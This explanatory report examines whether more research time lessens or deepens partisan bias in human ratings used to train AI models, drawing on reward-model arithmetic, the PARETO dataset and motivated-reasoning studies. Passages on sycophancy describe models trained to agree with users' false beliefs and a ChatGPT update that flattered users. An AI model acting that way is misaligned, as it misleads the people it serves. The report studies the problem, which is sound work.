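# Does More Research Time Reduce or Amplify Partisan Bias in Human Feedback?

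## What does the question mean, and how is partisan bias in ratings measured?

Human feedback means people's ratings or comparisons of AI answers, which developers use to train or test a model. The raters may be paid contractors, hired experts or ordinary users who press a thumbs-up button. Much of what they judge is not political, such as whether a summary is clear or a recipe makes sense. But people also ask chatbots about immigration, crime, vaccine side effects and election fraud. Most of the research studies Americans, and those of different parties often disagree about what is true on these topics. A rater with only a minute and no special knowledge may reward whichever answer sounds right to their own side.

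Giving raters more time is an obvious remedy for partisan bias, but it could make the bias worse. Raters who stop to think or look the matter up might correct a mistaken first impression. They might also use the time to collect reasons for what they already believed, which would make their ratings more partisan as well as slower and more expensive.

### From a rating to a trained habit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the usual way to train a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, on people's ratings. The model has already learned to produce text and to imitate good answers. Raters see a prompt with two of the model's answers and say which is better. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the most common format is a scale that runs, for instance, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Developers often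 reduce these ratings to a choice between A and B before training. The winning answer only has to be rated better than the other one, and both may be wrong.

Raters cannot score every answer that the model tries out in training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what they would prefer. It gives each answer a number, r, and the difference between two numbers yields the predicted chance that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

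P(rater prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred by a rater, and a one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%. Developers then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The raters are no longer involved at this stage, but the reward model's scores still reflect the sound judgments and mistakes they shared.

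Errors that raters do not share matter much less, because they point in different directions and cancel out over enough ratings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) calculates the effect of errors that do not cancel. The paper is about raters under stress and its figures are illustrative, but the arithmetic holds for any shared lean. If a fifth of the ratings come from people whose chance of preferring a certain kind of answer is 15 points higher than it should be, the overall preference for such answers moves from 50% to 53%, and the reward model scores them about 0.12 higher. Training then multiplies their odds by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. With λ at 0.1, the odds more than triple, so an answer that was as likely as its rival is now chosen over it 77% of the time. Real training only approximates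 this ideal, so the exact figure means little, but a three-point lean in the ratings can become a much larger one in the model's behaviour.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that, in general, training that pushes only lightly towards high reward increases sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief, if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. To see how often that happens, they took factual questions to which the user had attached a mistaken belief or challenge, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Selecting the top-scoring answer from a growing number of candidates made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others.

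Shapira and colleagues suggest that one possible source of the tilt is "self-agreement", in which the rater shares the user's misconception and prefers the answer that confirms it. They do not test this, and their questions were not mainly political. Still, a falsehood that is popular within a party is the sort of misconception that many raters would share.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists a new reward signal, built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among the likely causes. It also describes human ratings as one of several signals, alongside checks of correctness and safety. Developers also use AI systems as raters, and Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models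 is unknown. A partisan lean among human raters can therefore affect a model's behaviour, but outsiders cannot tell how much it does so in any given product.

### Facts, values and what counts as research

Whether a policy reduced crime is a factual question that evidence could in principle settle, even if the existing studies do not. Whether the policy was fair, or justified the loss of liberty, is a question of value. If Democrats and Republicans rate an answer about fairness differently, they may simply care about different things, and more research need not bring their ratings together. Disagreement points to error only on factual questions, where incompatible answers cannot both be right.

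Real prompts can mix questions of fact and value. The answer to "Did the policy work?" depends on crime rates and on what should count as working. Rating scales can mix them too. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) asked raters how misleading a news article was on a seven-point scale, and an article can mislead through emphasis or omission without stating anything false. They accept that when groups differ because of their values or experience, a designer may prefer to reveal the difference rather than remove it.

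Political balance and truth are also separate targets for a reward model. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested three open reward models trained on human preferences, using 13,855 matched pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. All three scored the left-leaning statements higher on average, though the tilt was reversed on taxation. This tilt doesn't measure error, because positions on taxes or the death penalty are largely value judgments. The team then trained its own reward models on true and false statements, after removing the openly political ones, and 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset still favoured the left-leaning side. The team found that neither leftover political content nor stylistic quirks explained most of this tilt.

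"More research time" needs taking apart as well, because experimenters have varied three quite different things.

The simplest form of extra research time is longer thinking. In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) gave people seven seconds to judge a headline while remembering a pattern of five dots, then showed them the same headline again with no time limit and nothing to memorise. People received no new information between the two judgments, so any change of mind came from thought alone.

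Raters who do their own searches get new information, but their choices determine what they find. Resnick and colleagues had one group search the web and paste in a link to the best evidence before rating each article. The search terms raters use and the results they click on can both reflect a party's view.

Raters who review supplied evidence don't make those choices, and whoever assembles the evidence controls its political balance. Another group in the same experiment did no searching and looked through up to four links that earlier raters had found: the most popular among liberals, among moderates, among conservatives and overall.

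A finding about one of these may not hold for the others, even if all three take equally long. In everyday speech, "research" mostly means looking things up, which an experiment on longer thinking does not test. In a Pew Research Center survey (2026), 82% of US adults said they at least sometimes "do their own research" to check a news story, with almost identical shares in both parties.

### Gap, concordance and discernment

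The partisan gap is the difference between the average judgments of two political groups on the same item. If 60% of party A's raters and 20% of party B's call a claim true, the gap is 40 points. Anyone can compute it without knowing whether the claim is true, which is a large part of its appeal, but it does not show why the groups differ.

The concordance effect measures partisan bias as the tendency to rate claims that favor one's own party as more accurate than claims that do not. Measuring it requires claims that favor each party. Bago and colleagues showed each participant sixteen real headlines, eight favoring Democrats and eight favoring Republicans, with four true and four false in each set. If A's raters accept 60% of the headlines favoring each party and B's raters accept 20%, the gap between the two groups averages 40 points, but nobody shows a concordance effect. The gap exists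 because A's raters are more credulous than B's, not because of party loyalty.

Discernment is how much more often a person accepts true claims than false ones. Someone who accepts 80% of the true headlines and 30% of the false ones has a discernment of 50 percentage points. A test of discernment must include true claims, because a person who rejects everything would get a perfect score on a list of false claims despite having no discernment.

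Clemm von Hohenberg (2023), in *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, argues that partisan bias is distinct from the ability to tell true news from false, and his results support this. He had 1,393 Americans judge news items from a random sample of 80. Conservatives told true from false less well than liberals did, but liberals favored news that suited their politics more strongly, and neither difference was large. In the registered report *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, people more readily believed news that suited their politics, whether or not it was true, but they were also slightly better at telling true from false within it.

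The choice of items can drive such results. Clemm von Hohenberg reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which Clinton supporters had discerned truth better than Trump supporters across 24 headlines. He drew 16 of the headlines at random 500 times, keeping the balance of true and false and of left and right. Clinton supporters did significantly better in only 49.2% of the draws. A difference between the parties on two dozen hand-picked headlines may therefore reflect the headlines as much as the people. Experiments on research time are less exposed to this problem because they compare judgments of the same items with and without research, but research might still help on one set of claims and hurt on another.

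### One false claim, three outcomes

A simple model, which Resnick and colleagues proposed to make sense of their crowd-worker experiment, shows how these quantities relate:

rating = truth + group offset + rater noise

Truth is the correct rating of the item, which nobody observes directly. Rater noise is the scatter of individual ratings around their group's average, and averaging more raters reduces its effect. The group offset is the error that remains however many of the group's ratings are averaged. It can come from a lack of expertise or from ideology, and it is impossible to tell which from the ratings alone.

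Take the average rating of each party and subtract one from the other. Noise averages out, truth appears in both terms and cancels, and what remains is

partisan gap = offset of A − offset of B

So the gap contains no information about the truth. The average rating from a pool with equal numbers from each party differs from the truth by half the sum of the two offsets. Research could change either this sum or the gap, which is the difference between the offsets, without changing the other.

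Suppose a false claim suits party A, and before any research 60% of A's raters and 20% of B's call it true. The gap is 40 points, and the average error (the share of the balanced pool that gets it wrong) is 40%. The table compares this with three possible results of giving everyone more research time. The last column applies the reward-model formula to the ratings, assuming for simplicity that each rater prefers the answer that matches their own verdict. A positive number means training would favour the false answer.

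| | A: "true" | B: "true" | Partisan gap | Average error | Reward lead of the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before research | 60% | 20% | 40 points | 40% | −0.41 |
| Both improve, A more | 45% | 15% | 30 points | 30% | −0.85 |
| Both get worse, B more | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 60% | +0.41 |
| Both improve, B more | 50% | 5% | 45 points | 27.5% | −0.97 |

When the figures go to 45 and 15, both groups become more accurate and the gap between them narrows. At 70 and 50 the gap has halved, which would count as a success in a study of polarisation, yet most of the pool now believes the falsehood. This could happen if both groups searched and landed on the same misleading pages. This row has the smallest gap, but it is the only one in which training would teach the model the false answer. At 50 and 5 both parties have become more accurate, but the gap has widened because B's raters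 learned more than A's. That wider partisan gap would be a bad reason to stop raters from doing research.

A study that reports only the gap or only accuracy therefore does not show which of these rows it has found. Testing a single false claim is also not enough. Raters who went from 60 and 20 to 50 and 5 may have learned something about that claim, or they may have become more suspicious of every claim, including true ones. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only by measuring discernment.

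### Who decides what is true

Researchers must decide which answers are correct to measure accuracy and discernment, but not to measure the gap. On questions such as the causes of climate change, they usually use the scientific consensus. For news, they rely on professionals. Clemm von Hohenberg used verdicts from three fact-checking sites, Snopes, PolitiFact and Truth or Fiction, and checked the remaining items himself. Resnick and colleagues hired four journalists and called their judgment an "alloyed gold standard", meaning the best available but imperfect.

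Many of the people under study would reject that standard. *Most Republicans Say Fact Checkers Are Biased* (Political Wire, 2019) reports a Pew survey in which 70% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats said that fact-checkers tend to favour one side. Pew Research Center (2026) also found that 61% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans, including those who lean towards each party, have confidence in journalists to act in the public's best interests. The objection matters for measurement because, if the answer key leans towards one party, raters who move towards that party will appear to become more accurate.

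*Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans* (Greene, Pisharody and colleagues, 2024) counted how often fact-checkers examined each member of Congress from 2018 to 2021 and found that they did not examine Republicans more often than Democrats. This is evidence against a crude version of the charge of bias, but it concerns only whom the checkers pick, and a critic may care more about their verdicts. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared how *The Washington Post* and PolitiFact had rated statements by Donald Trump. The two agreed almost completely on whether a statement was true but only moderately on how deceptive it was, which is a reason to trust a true-or-false key more than a graded one. Agreement between checkers shows that their verdicts have little noise, but it doesn't rule out a bias that they share.

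Resnick and colleagues faced this problem in their own data. The journalists' ratings were closer to those of liberal raters than to those of conservative ones. The liberals may have judged the articles more expertly, or the journalists may have shared their lean, and the ratings are consistent with either explanation. When the team repeated the analysis for 207 of the articles with three professional fact-checkers instead of the journalists, the results were much the same. The findings are therefore unlikely to be due to four unusual journalists, but journalists and fact-checkers could still share a lean.

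## How much do raters' politics affect their ratings of AI answers?

On contested policy questions, people who hold the position an AI answer argues for give it an average approval of about 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and people who oppose that position give it slightly under 0.5. When an answer gives both positions equal space, the two groups rate it almost identically, at just under 0.7.

These figures come from PARETO, a dataset of 208,152 ratings by 7,434 Americans that Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected and released in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. The questions are about values, so the differences in ratings measure disagreement rather than error, but they show how strongly politics can affect a rating.

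### The PARETO study

The team chose 20 issues that divide Americans, including abortion, deportation, carbon taxes and school vouchers. For each issue, they took a standard question from past opinion surveys, such as whether abortion should be legal, and used people's answers to define the two sides. They then picked ten prompts per issue, almost all from Reddit posts, and edited them lightly. The prompts ranged from neutral questions to heated ones on either side. One of the milder ones was "Why isn't affirmative action racist?"

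Each prompt had eight answers of about 150 words each. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer arguing for the policy, one arguing against it, and one balanced answer. The balanced answer condensed the other two into paragraphs of equal length and took no side.

Each participant received four issues at random. For each one, they stated their own position, read one answer without knowing which model had written it, and rated how much they agreed with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response". The 208,152 ratings therefore come from 29,736 readings of an answer.

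Stray and colleagues compared people on opposite sides of each issue rather than members of opposite parties. Many participants held both liberal and conservative positions, and their views on labor unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to their views on other issues. Grouping the same people by party would probably have produced smaller rating gaps.

| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Liberal minus conservative |
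|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | −0.26 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | +0.28 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | +0.01 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | +0.12 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | +0.07 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | +0.06 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | +0.01 |

(Some differences do not match the columns exactly because of rounding.)

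The liberal side rated four of the five default answers higher than the conservative side did, and the gap was largest for GPT's. But on school vouchers and legal protection for hate speech, the conservative side gave most of the defaults the higher rating. Grok's gap averaged near zero, though its answers did better with the liberal side on abortion and with the conservative side on deportation.

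These averages also show when the politics of a rater pool would change the result. People on the liberal side slightly preferred GPT's default answer to its balanced one, while people on the conservative side clearly preferred the balanced one, so the default would have the higher average only in a pool that was more than about 73% liberal. Either one-sided answer would beat the balanced one only if about 78% of the pool were on its side. But the two one-sided answers would tie in an evenly split pool, so a bare majority would decide between them. This is worrying for factual questions, where one of the two answers may be right and the other wrong.

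There is less evidence on ratings of factual material, and it is mixed. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), crowd workers labelled social media posts about US elections. Their ideology was moderately associated with whether they called a post speculation (0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1), but their party was barely associated with whether they called it a conspiracy theory (0.07). Raters agreed with one another comparatively well about speculation, so decent overall agreement does not rule out an effect of politics.

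On the social network X, users write and rate notes that correct misleading posts. According to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated AI-written notes higher than human-written ones. The difference was largest among neutral raters and smallest among right-leaning ones.

### Balanced approval and false answers

Stray and colleagues collected their data to test a definition of neutrality. An answer is on the "Pareto frontier" if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer is the one on this frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval, which the team calls the point of maximum equal approval.

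The frontier condition excludes answers that both sides dislike equally. Grok's default answer had almost equal approval from both sides, but it was on the frontier for only 5% of the issues because other answers scored higher with both. The balanced answer met the full definition on 60% of the issues, and the runner-up did on 15%. Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. On some topics, the balanced answer got less approval than an answer that argued for one side. The gap was particularly large on abortion, where the conservative side's approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the answer that argued the conservative case. One participant rejected the balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

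On a factual question, that participant could be right. Suppose again that a false claim suits party A, and that a model can affirm the claim, deny it, or give each view a paragraph and leave the matter open. If raters reacted as they did in PARETO, party A would rate these answers about 0.74, 0.47 and 0.68, and party B would rate them 0.48, 0.75 and 0.69. All three are on the frontier, but the definition selects the third answer over the second, which is correct, because party A rates the second so low.

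The failure is worse when a falsehood is popular in both parties. Both sides may then prefer the answer that repeats it to the correction, which would leave the correction off the frontier. Equal approval, like any small partisan gap, doesn't show that the raters are right.

Stray and colleagues limit their study to values and accept that approval is not the same as truth. They respond to this limitation by arguing that most real controversies mix facts with values, and that many factual disputes are really about which sources to trust. This is often so, but some disputed questions, such as whether the murder rate fell last year, still have factual answers. Stray and colleagues also argue that balanced approval should favor accuracy anyway, because people will mark down misleading arguments from the other side, but they leave testing this to future work.

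The second reply assumes that somebody on the other side can recognise a misleading argument. PARETO's participants had roughly three minutes to read each answer, rate it and write a comment, and none of the seven statements was about the answer's accuracy. Adding one might not have changed much. The team found that ratings of approval, fairness and bias rose and fell together, and cites earlier research in which people's judgments of a news story's accuracy followed the same pattern. A rater who doesn't know the facts and doesn't look them up has little to go on except prior belief. The experiments on research time address whether giving raters time to check would improve on that.

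Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that a model that presents opposing views as equals can make a weak one look credible. If the quality of information differs between political camps, a model that treats them evenly may have to include misinformation. They recommend that developers choose partial forms of neutrality to suit each question, so someone must first decide whether the evidence has settled it.

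### The raters and their instructions

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) calls for Claude to be factually accurate on every topic and to present multiple perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts an answer as biased if it selectively covers one perspective where several legitimate ones exist. Neither rule requires an answer to present an opposing view on a settled fact.

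Neither document contains instructions for human raters, such as whether to look up a disputed fact or how many minutes to spend on it. Nor does either give figures on the politics, country or pay of the companies' raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list rater demographics, working conditions and individual rating histories among the data that companies keep private. Without these data, outsiders cannot calculate the partisan gap in a developer's own pool of raters.

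Public information about the rater workforce comes mostly from press reports, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk summarise. Large AI companies hire raters through outside vendors, often in regionally concentrated teams and for low take-home pay. Raters outside the United States may have no loyalty to an American party, though they may still have views on the same disputes.

PARETO's pool is much better documented, but it was a research sample. Its participants were US residents recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Their average age was 40, and there were more women than men. Pilot rounds had attracted too many liberals, so the team set quotas of 45% conservatives, 15% moderates and 40% liberals. The liberal and moderate places filled within days at $2.25 for an estimated ten minutes, but the team raised the pay to $3.00 to find enough conservatives. A developer that recruited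 this way without quotas could easily end up with a liberal-leaning pool.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for another source of bias, the rater's state of mind. They hypothesize that people who spend long periods rating distressing material come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. They derive five predictions, including that this preference grows with exposure and that models trained on these ratings are most effusive on prompts about trauma or loneliness. In a planned pilot, they would give 200 prompts to three versions of Tulu 3, an open model, and measure the emotional style of the answers.

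The audit has no data yet. Its pilot would test only whether the measures of style work, not whether tired or distressed raters caused that style. Testing the prediction about exposure would require records that only the companies hold. The audit also concerns strain on raters, not their politics, but two of its arguments apply to any bias that raters share.

If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between the judgments of people in the same group is 0.1, their ratings carry as much information as those of about 48 independent raters (1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1)). Nobody has measured the real correlation, but a large number of raters is still weak evidence of a broad range of opinion if they come from a few places.

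The other concerns quality control. Developers commonly test a reward model by checking whether it predicts ratings they held back from training. If those ratings come from the same pool of raters as the training ratings, any political lean the raters share will appear in both sets, and the reward model will score well for reproducing it.

### Political lean in reward models

A left-leaning reward model does not necessarily mean that its raters lean left. Fulay and colleagues found a left lean in most of the reward models they trained on true and false statements, which came from science questions, claims checked against Wikipedia, a set of common misconceptions and a list of obvious facts. The training data included no ratings of which answer people preferred, so raters' political preferences cannot have directly caused the lean in these models.

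The left lean usually grew with the size of the model. It was strongest on labor unions, but right-leaning statements scored higher on the death penalty. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the models may have picked up political associations earlier, when they learned to predict text from large collections of documents. Their largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. An AI model wrote the political test statements.

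Later training seems to add to any political lean that models pick up while learning to predict text. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) compared chat models with base models, which have not yet been trained to hold a conversation. The chat models leaned further left on all four measures. But training a base model to chat combines human-written examples with human or AI feedback, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the raters.

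The word "left" may be too crude. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) had seven open reward models score every possible answer to 493 opinion-survey questions, converted the scores to percentages, and compared them with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models most closely matched people from the South who had less formal education, and poorly matched groups with more extreme ideologies on either side. The order in which the political parties matched, from closest to furthest, was much the same across models, even though the models came from different developers.

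Yang's result need not contradict that of Fulay and colleagues, who measured which of two opposed statements scored higher. Yang measured the spread of scores over all the answers to a question. On that measure, a model without firm preferences would tend to resemble a group whose members disagree. Neither result shows what the raters' politics were.

### AI judges of political slant

Developers now leave some of the rating to AI judges, models that score other models' answers against written criteria. Whether those ratings are biased depends on the judge model and the people who wrote its criteria, rather than on the pool of human raters.

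OpenAI used GPT-5 to check answers to about 500 prompts for five kinds of bias, including one-sided coverage and personal political opinions. The evaluation excluded answers that involve web search. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether models gave equally good help to opposing political requests. On a sample of the same material, Claude and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise.

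As with fact-checkers, close agreement does not rule out a shared bias, and models that learned from similar text and feedback may well have one. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), three AI judges scored test passages on a scale where positive numbers meant left-leaning. They gave a clearly left-leaning passage an average of 50, a clearly right-leaning one −62, and a supposedly balanced one 15.5. The judges agreed closely throughout the study, but either the balanced passage leaned left or their shared idea of the center was off.

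Judges also differ in how strictly they judge bias. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), AI judges of encyclopedia articles mostly agreed on which source was more biased but differed considerably in strictness. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* traces one disagreement between GPT-5 and Claude to answers that were polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one answer was like this, while Claude, working from the same instructions, failed such pairs.

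Comparisons with people partly support using AI judges. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the text-labelling tasks of 14 political science papers with 13 models, three trained coders and 165 crowd workers. Recent models agreed with the trained coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other, and considerably more often than the crowd workers did. Models and people had trouble with the same texts, and clearer labelling rules helped both. AI judges matched people less closely when judging the slant of AI answers. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average score of three AI judges correlated at 0.63 with that of three human volunteers on 100 answers. The AI scores therefore left about 60% of the variation in the human scores unexplained, though three volunteers from one laboratory are a weak benchmark.

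Where a judge model places the political center matters most when developers train on its scores. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Qwen3-14B, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. For part of the training, they generated a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic and gave the highest reward to helpful answers that fell midway between the two. The model's score for treating opposing topics evenly rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, higher than any of the leading models they tested. They used a different judge, GPT-5.5, for this measurement because judges vary in how much asymmetry they count as bias.

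This substantially improves even treatment. For factual disputes, though, it has the same weakness as balanced approval, because if one of the two answers is true, the midpoint is partly false. A judge's own habits can also enter the training data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that Tulu 3 was trained partly on GPT-4o's preference ratings, so a lean in those ratings could have reached Tulu 3 without any new human rating.

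## Why might more reasoning deepen a partisan judgment?

Many psychologists think people use much of their reasoning about political questions to defend the answer they started with, so more reasoning can push opposing sides further apart. Others think most mistakes come from reasoning too little. Some of what looks like political bias may be careful reasoning by people who started from different beliefs and trust different sources.

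### Accuracy goals and directional goals

Much of the later research uses a distinction from Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) between accuracy goals and directional goals. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants a particular answer.

Experimenters create accuracy goals by making mistakes matter more without making any one answer more attractive. For example, they might tell people to expect to justify their judgments to others. In the studies that Kunda reviewed, people with accuracy goals relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes, and time pressure made the same errors worse. But expecting to justify a judgment reduced errors only if people knew about it before they saw the information. Accuracy goals also did not help people who knew no better method, and could even do harm, because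 people who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant details.

People with a directional goal search their memories for facts and rules that would support the conclusion they want, and combine these into a case. They accept the conclusion if the case seems good enough to persuade a neutral observer. Otherwise, they often have to accept the unwelcome answer. They don't notice that the search was one-sided, so they keep what Kunda calls an "illusion of objectivity".

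Under this theory, more research time could either amplify or reduce partisan bias. A rater with one minute has only memory to draw on. With ten minutes and a search engine, the same rater can build a better case for the answer they prefer, but may also find evidence too strong to explain away.

### The capital punishment experiment

Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979) is the classic study of how people treat unwelcome evidence. The team surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and picked 48 with strong and consistent views, half in favor and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. For each study, the student first saw a card with only the result, then a description of the method with critics' objections. After each step,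 students rated how far their views had moved, on a scale from −8 to 8. They also rated how well conducted and how convincing each study was.

Both sides thought the study supporting their own view was better. This is biased assimilation, which means accepting welcome evidence easily while looking for faults in unwelcome evidence. Both sides also reported that the mixed evidence had strengthened their original position, an effect the team called attitude polarization.

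In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure online with 118 people. The table gives the main results of both experiments. Positive numbers favor the death penalty or the study that supported it.

| | Original: supporters | Original: opponents | Replication: supporters | Replication: opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality rating of the pro-deterrence study minus the other | +3.1 | −1.8 | +3.2 | −2.8 |
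| Reported change in attitude, results only | +0.6 | −0.5 | +3.1 | −3.1 |
| Reported change in attitude, after details and criticism | +1.5 | −1.7 | +2.6 | −3.1 |

Biased assimilation replicated almost exactly. The lower two rows are more relevant to research time because they show what happened when people had more to read and think about. In the original experiment, the gap between the two sides grew from 1.1 points after the bare results to 3.2 after the details. In the replication, the gap was already about six points after the bare results, and the details did not widen it.

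Both experiments also measured change by asking people how far their views had moved, which is a problem because a supporter of the death penalty may report moving towards it simply as another way of expressing support. In four follow-up studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation, which correlated with the changes people reported. But Guess and Coppock note that no replication has found polarization by comparing attitudes measured before and after people saw the evidence. Kuhn and Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), separated people who went from a moderate view to an extreme one from people who began neutral and formed an opinion. They found that moderate views did become extreme, but infrequently.

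Guess and Coppock mainly criticize the original experiment for having no control group. All 48 students saw the same mixed evidence, so nobody could tell how the evidence had affected their views. In their own experiment, Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence people saw on each side. Each study that found no deterrent effect lowered belief in deterrence among conservatives by about 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, and among liberals by about 0.2. Each study that found a deterrent effect raised belief by about 0.3 points among liberals and 0.1 among conservatives, though the last figure is too small to distinguish from zero. People mostly moved in the direction of the evidence, even when most of their own side would not welcome it.

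These results are compatible with biased assimilation, because people can call a study poor and still shift their beliefs a little towards its conclusion. That shift is less reassuring for human feedback than it would be for public opinion, because developers train on the ratings and never see the beliefs. A rater who learns something from an unwelcome answer but still marks it down passes the bias on to the model.

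### Arguing with unwelcome evidence

If people judge unwelcome evidence more harshly, they may also spend longer on it. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker.

Taber and Lodge (2006) studied the process in more detail in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*. They ran two experiments on affirmative action and gun control, with 126 and 136 political science students at Stony Brook University. The students rated the strength of eight arguments, four on each side, while a computer secretly timed them. In the second experiment, they also wrote down their thoughts about four of the arguments. Taber and Lodge told the students to be fair and put feelings aside, and said they would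 have to explain the controversy to other students. By Kunda's reasoning, these instructions should have encouraged accuracy.

Students still rated arguments for their own side as stronger. This bias was clearest among those who knew the most about politics and those with the strongest views, while those who knew the least or had weak views showed little or none. Students also commented far more on arguments against their side, and almost all of those comments were critical.

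The timing results are weaker. Students overall spent only one or two seconds longer on arguments they disagreed with, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The difference was clearer among the most knowledgeable students and those with strong views, who spent four to seven seconds longer, an increase of 25 to 50%. Students with little knowledge and weak views spent longer on the arguments they agreed with.

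In another task, students chose eight arguments to read from a grid of sixteen, each labelled with the organisation that supplied it. The most knowledgeable students took 70 to 75% of their choices from groups on their own side. A well-informed opponent of gun control typically opened six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from groups on the other side. This task resembles a web search more than the rating task does. The result suggests that political knowledge can help people find support for what they already think.

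Taber and Lodge measured attitudes before and after each task with six questions, rather than asking people how much they had changed. They found polarization only among students whose reading or rating had been one-sided. After rating the affirmative action arguments, for example, the most knowledgeable third held views about 27% more extreme than before. But everyone read arguments, so this experiment also lacked a control group. Students brought their knowledge and one-sidedness to the experiment, so other differences between them could explain the result.

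Taber and Lodge also let the students choose how long to read. People may spend longer on an argument because they dislike it, but that does not mean making everyone spend longer would make them dislike it more.

*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) distinguishes two ways a preference could bias judgment. People might accept welcome claims quickly and examine unwelcome ones at length, or they might think equally hard about both but apply different standards to each. Requiring raters to check every claim for the same length of time could reduce the bias from uneven effort, but it would do little about double standards. Hutmacher and colleagues think both processes may operate together and that researchers have not yet separated them well.

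Uneven standards could greatly affect a rating. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* reports that experimenters found people's ratings of an argument's quality depended about three times as much on whether it fitted their beliefs as on its actual quality.

### Reasoning for the group

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that people want to reach partisan conclusions because of identity-protective cognition, which keeps their beliefs in line with their group's. Writing for his Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan doubts that many people define themselves by an ideology, but he says they do have ties to others who tend to share values that matter politically. A person's party is therefore a rough guide to their group.

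Protecting the group's belief can be rational for an individual, even if everyone is worse off when everyone does it. One person's opinion on gun control has almost no effect on policy or on that person's safety, so being wrong does them very little harm. Disagreeing with friends and colleagues on a question that has become a test of loyalty could harm them much more.

Raters are in a different position because friends and colleagues do not normally see their ratings, so a disloyal rating should not hurt them socially. But an individual rater usually faces no consequences for a partisan mistake either. If people protect their group's beliefs mainly because others are watching, they should do so less when rating privately, though they may still do it if it has become a habit.

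In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan argues that goals can unconsciously steer slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions, and that even expert scientists are sometimes prone to this. If so, people who are good with numbers would be better equipped to defend their group's position. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013) reported an experiment on gun-control data in which people with stronger numerical skills were more polarized.

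The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber raise a similar worry for a different reason. They proposed in 2011 that human reasoning evolved mainly to persuade other people and to judge their arguments. Someone preparing to persuade others has little use for reasons against their own position, so people who reason alone mostly collect reasons in favor of it. This does less harm in a discussion, because someone else supplies the objections.

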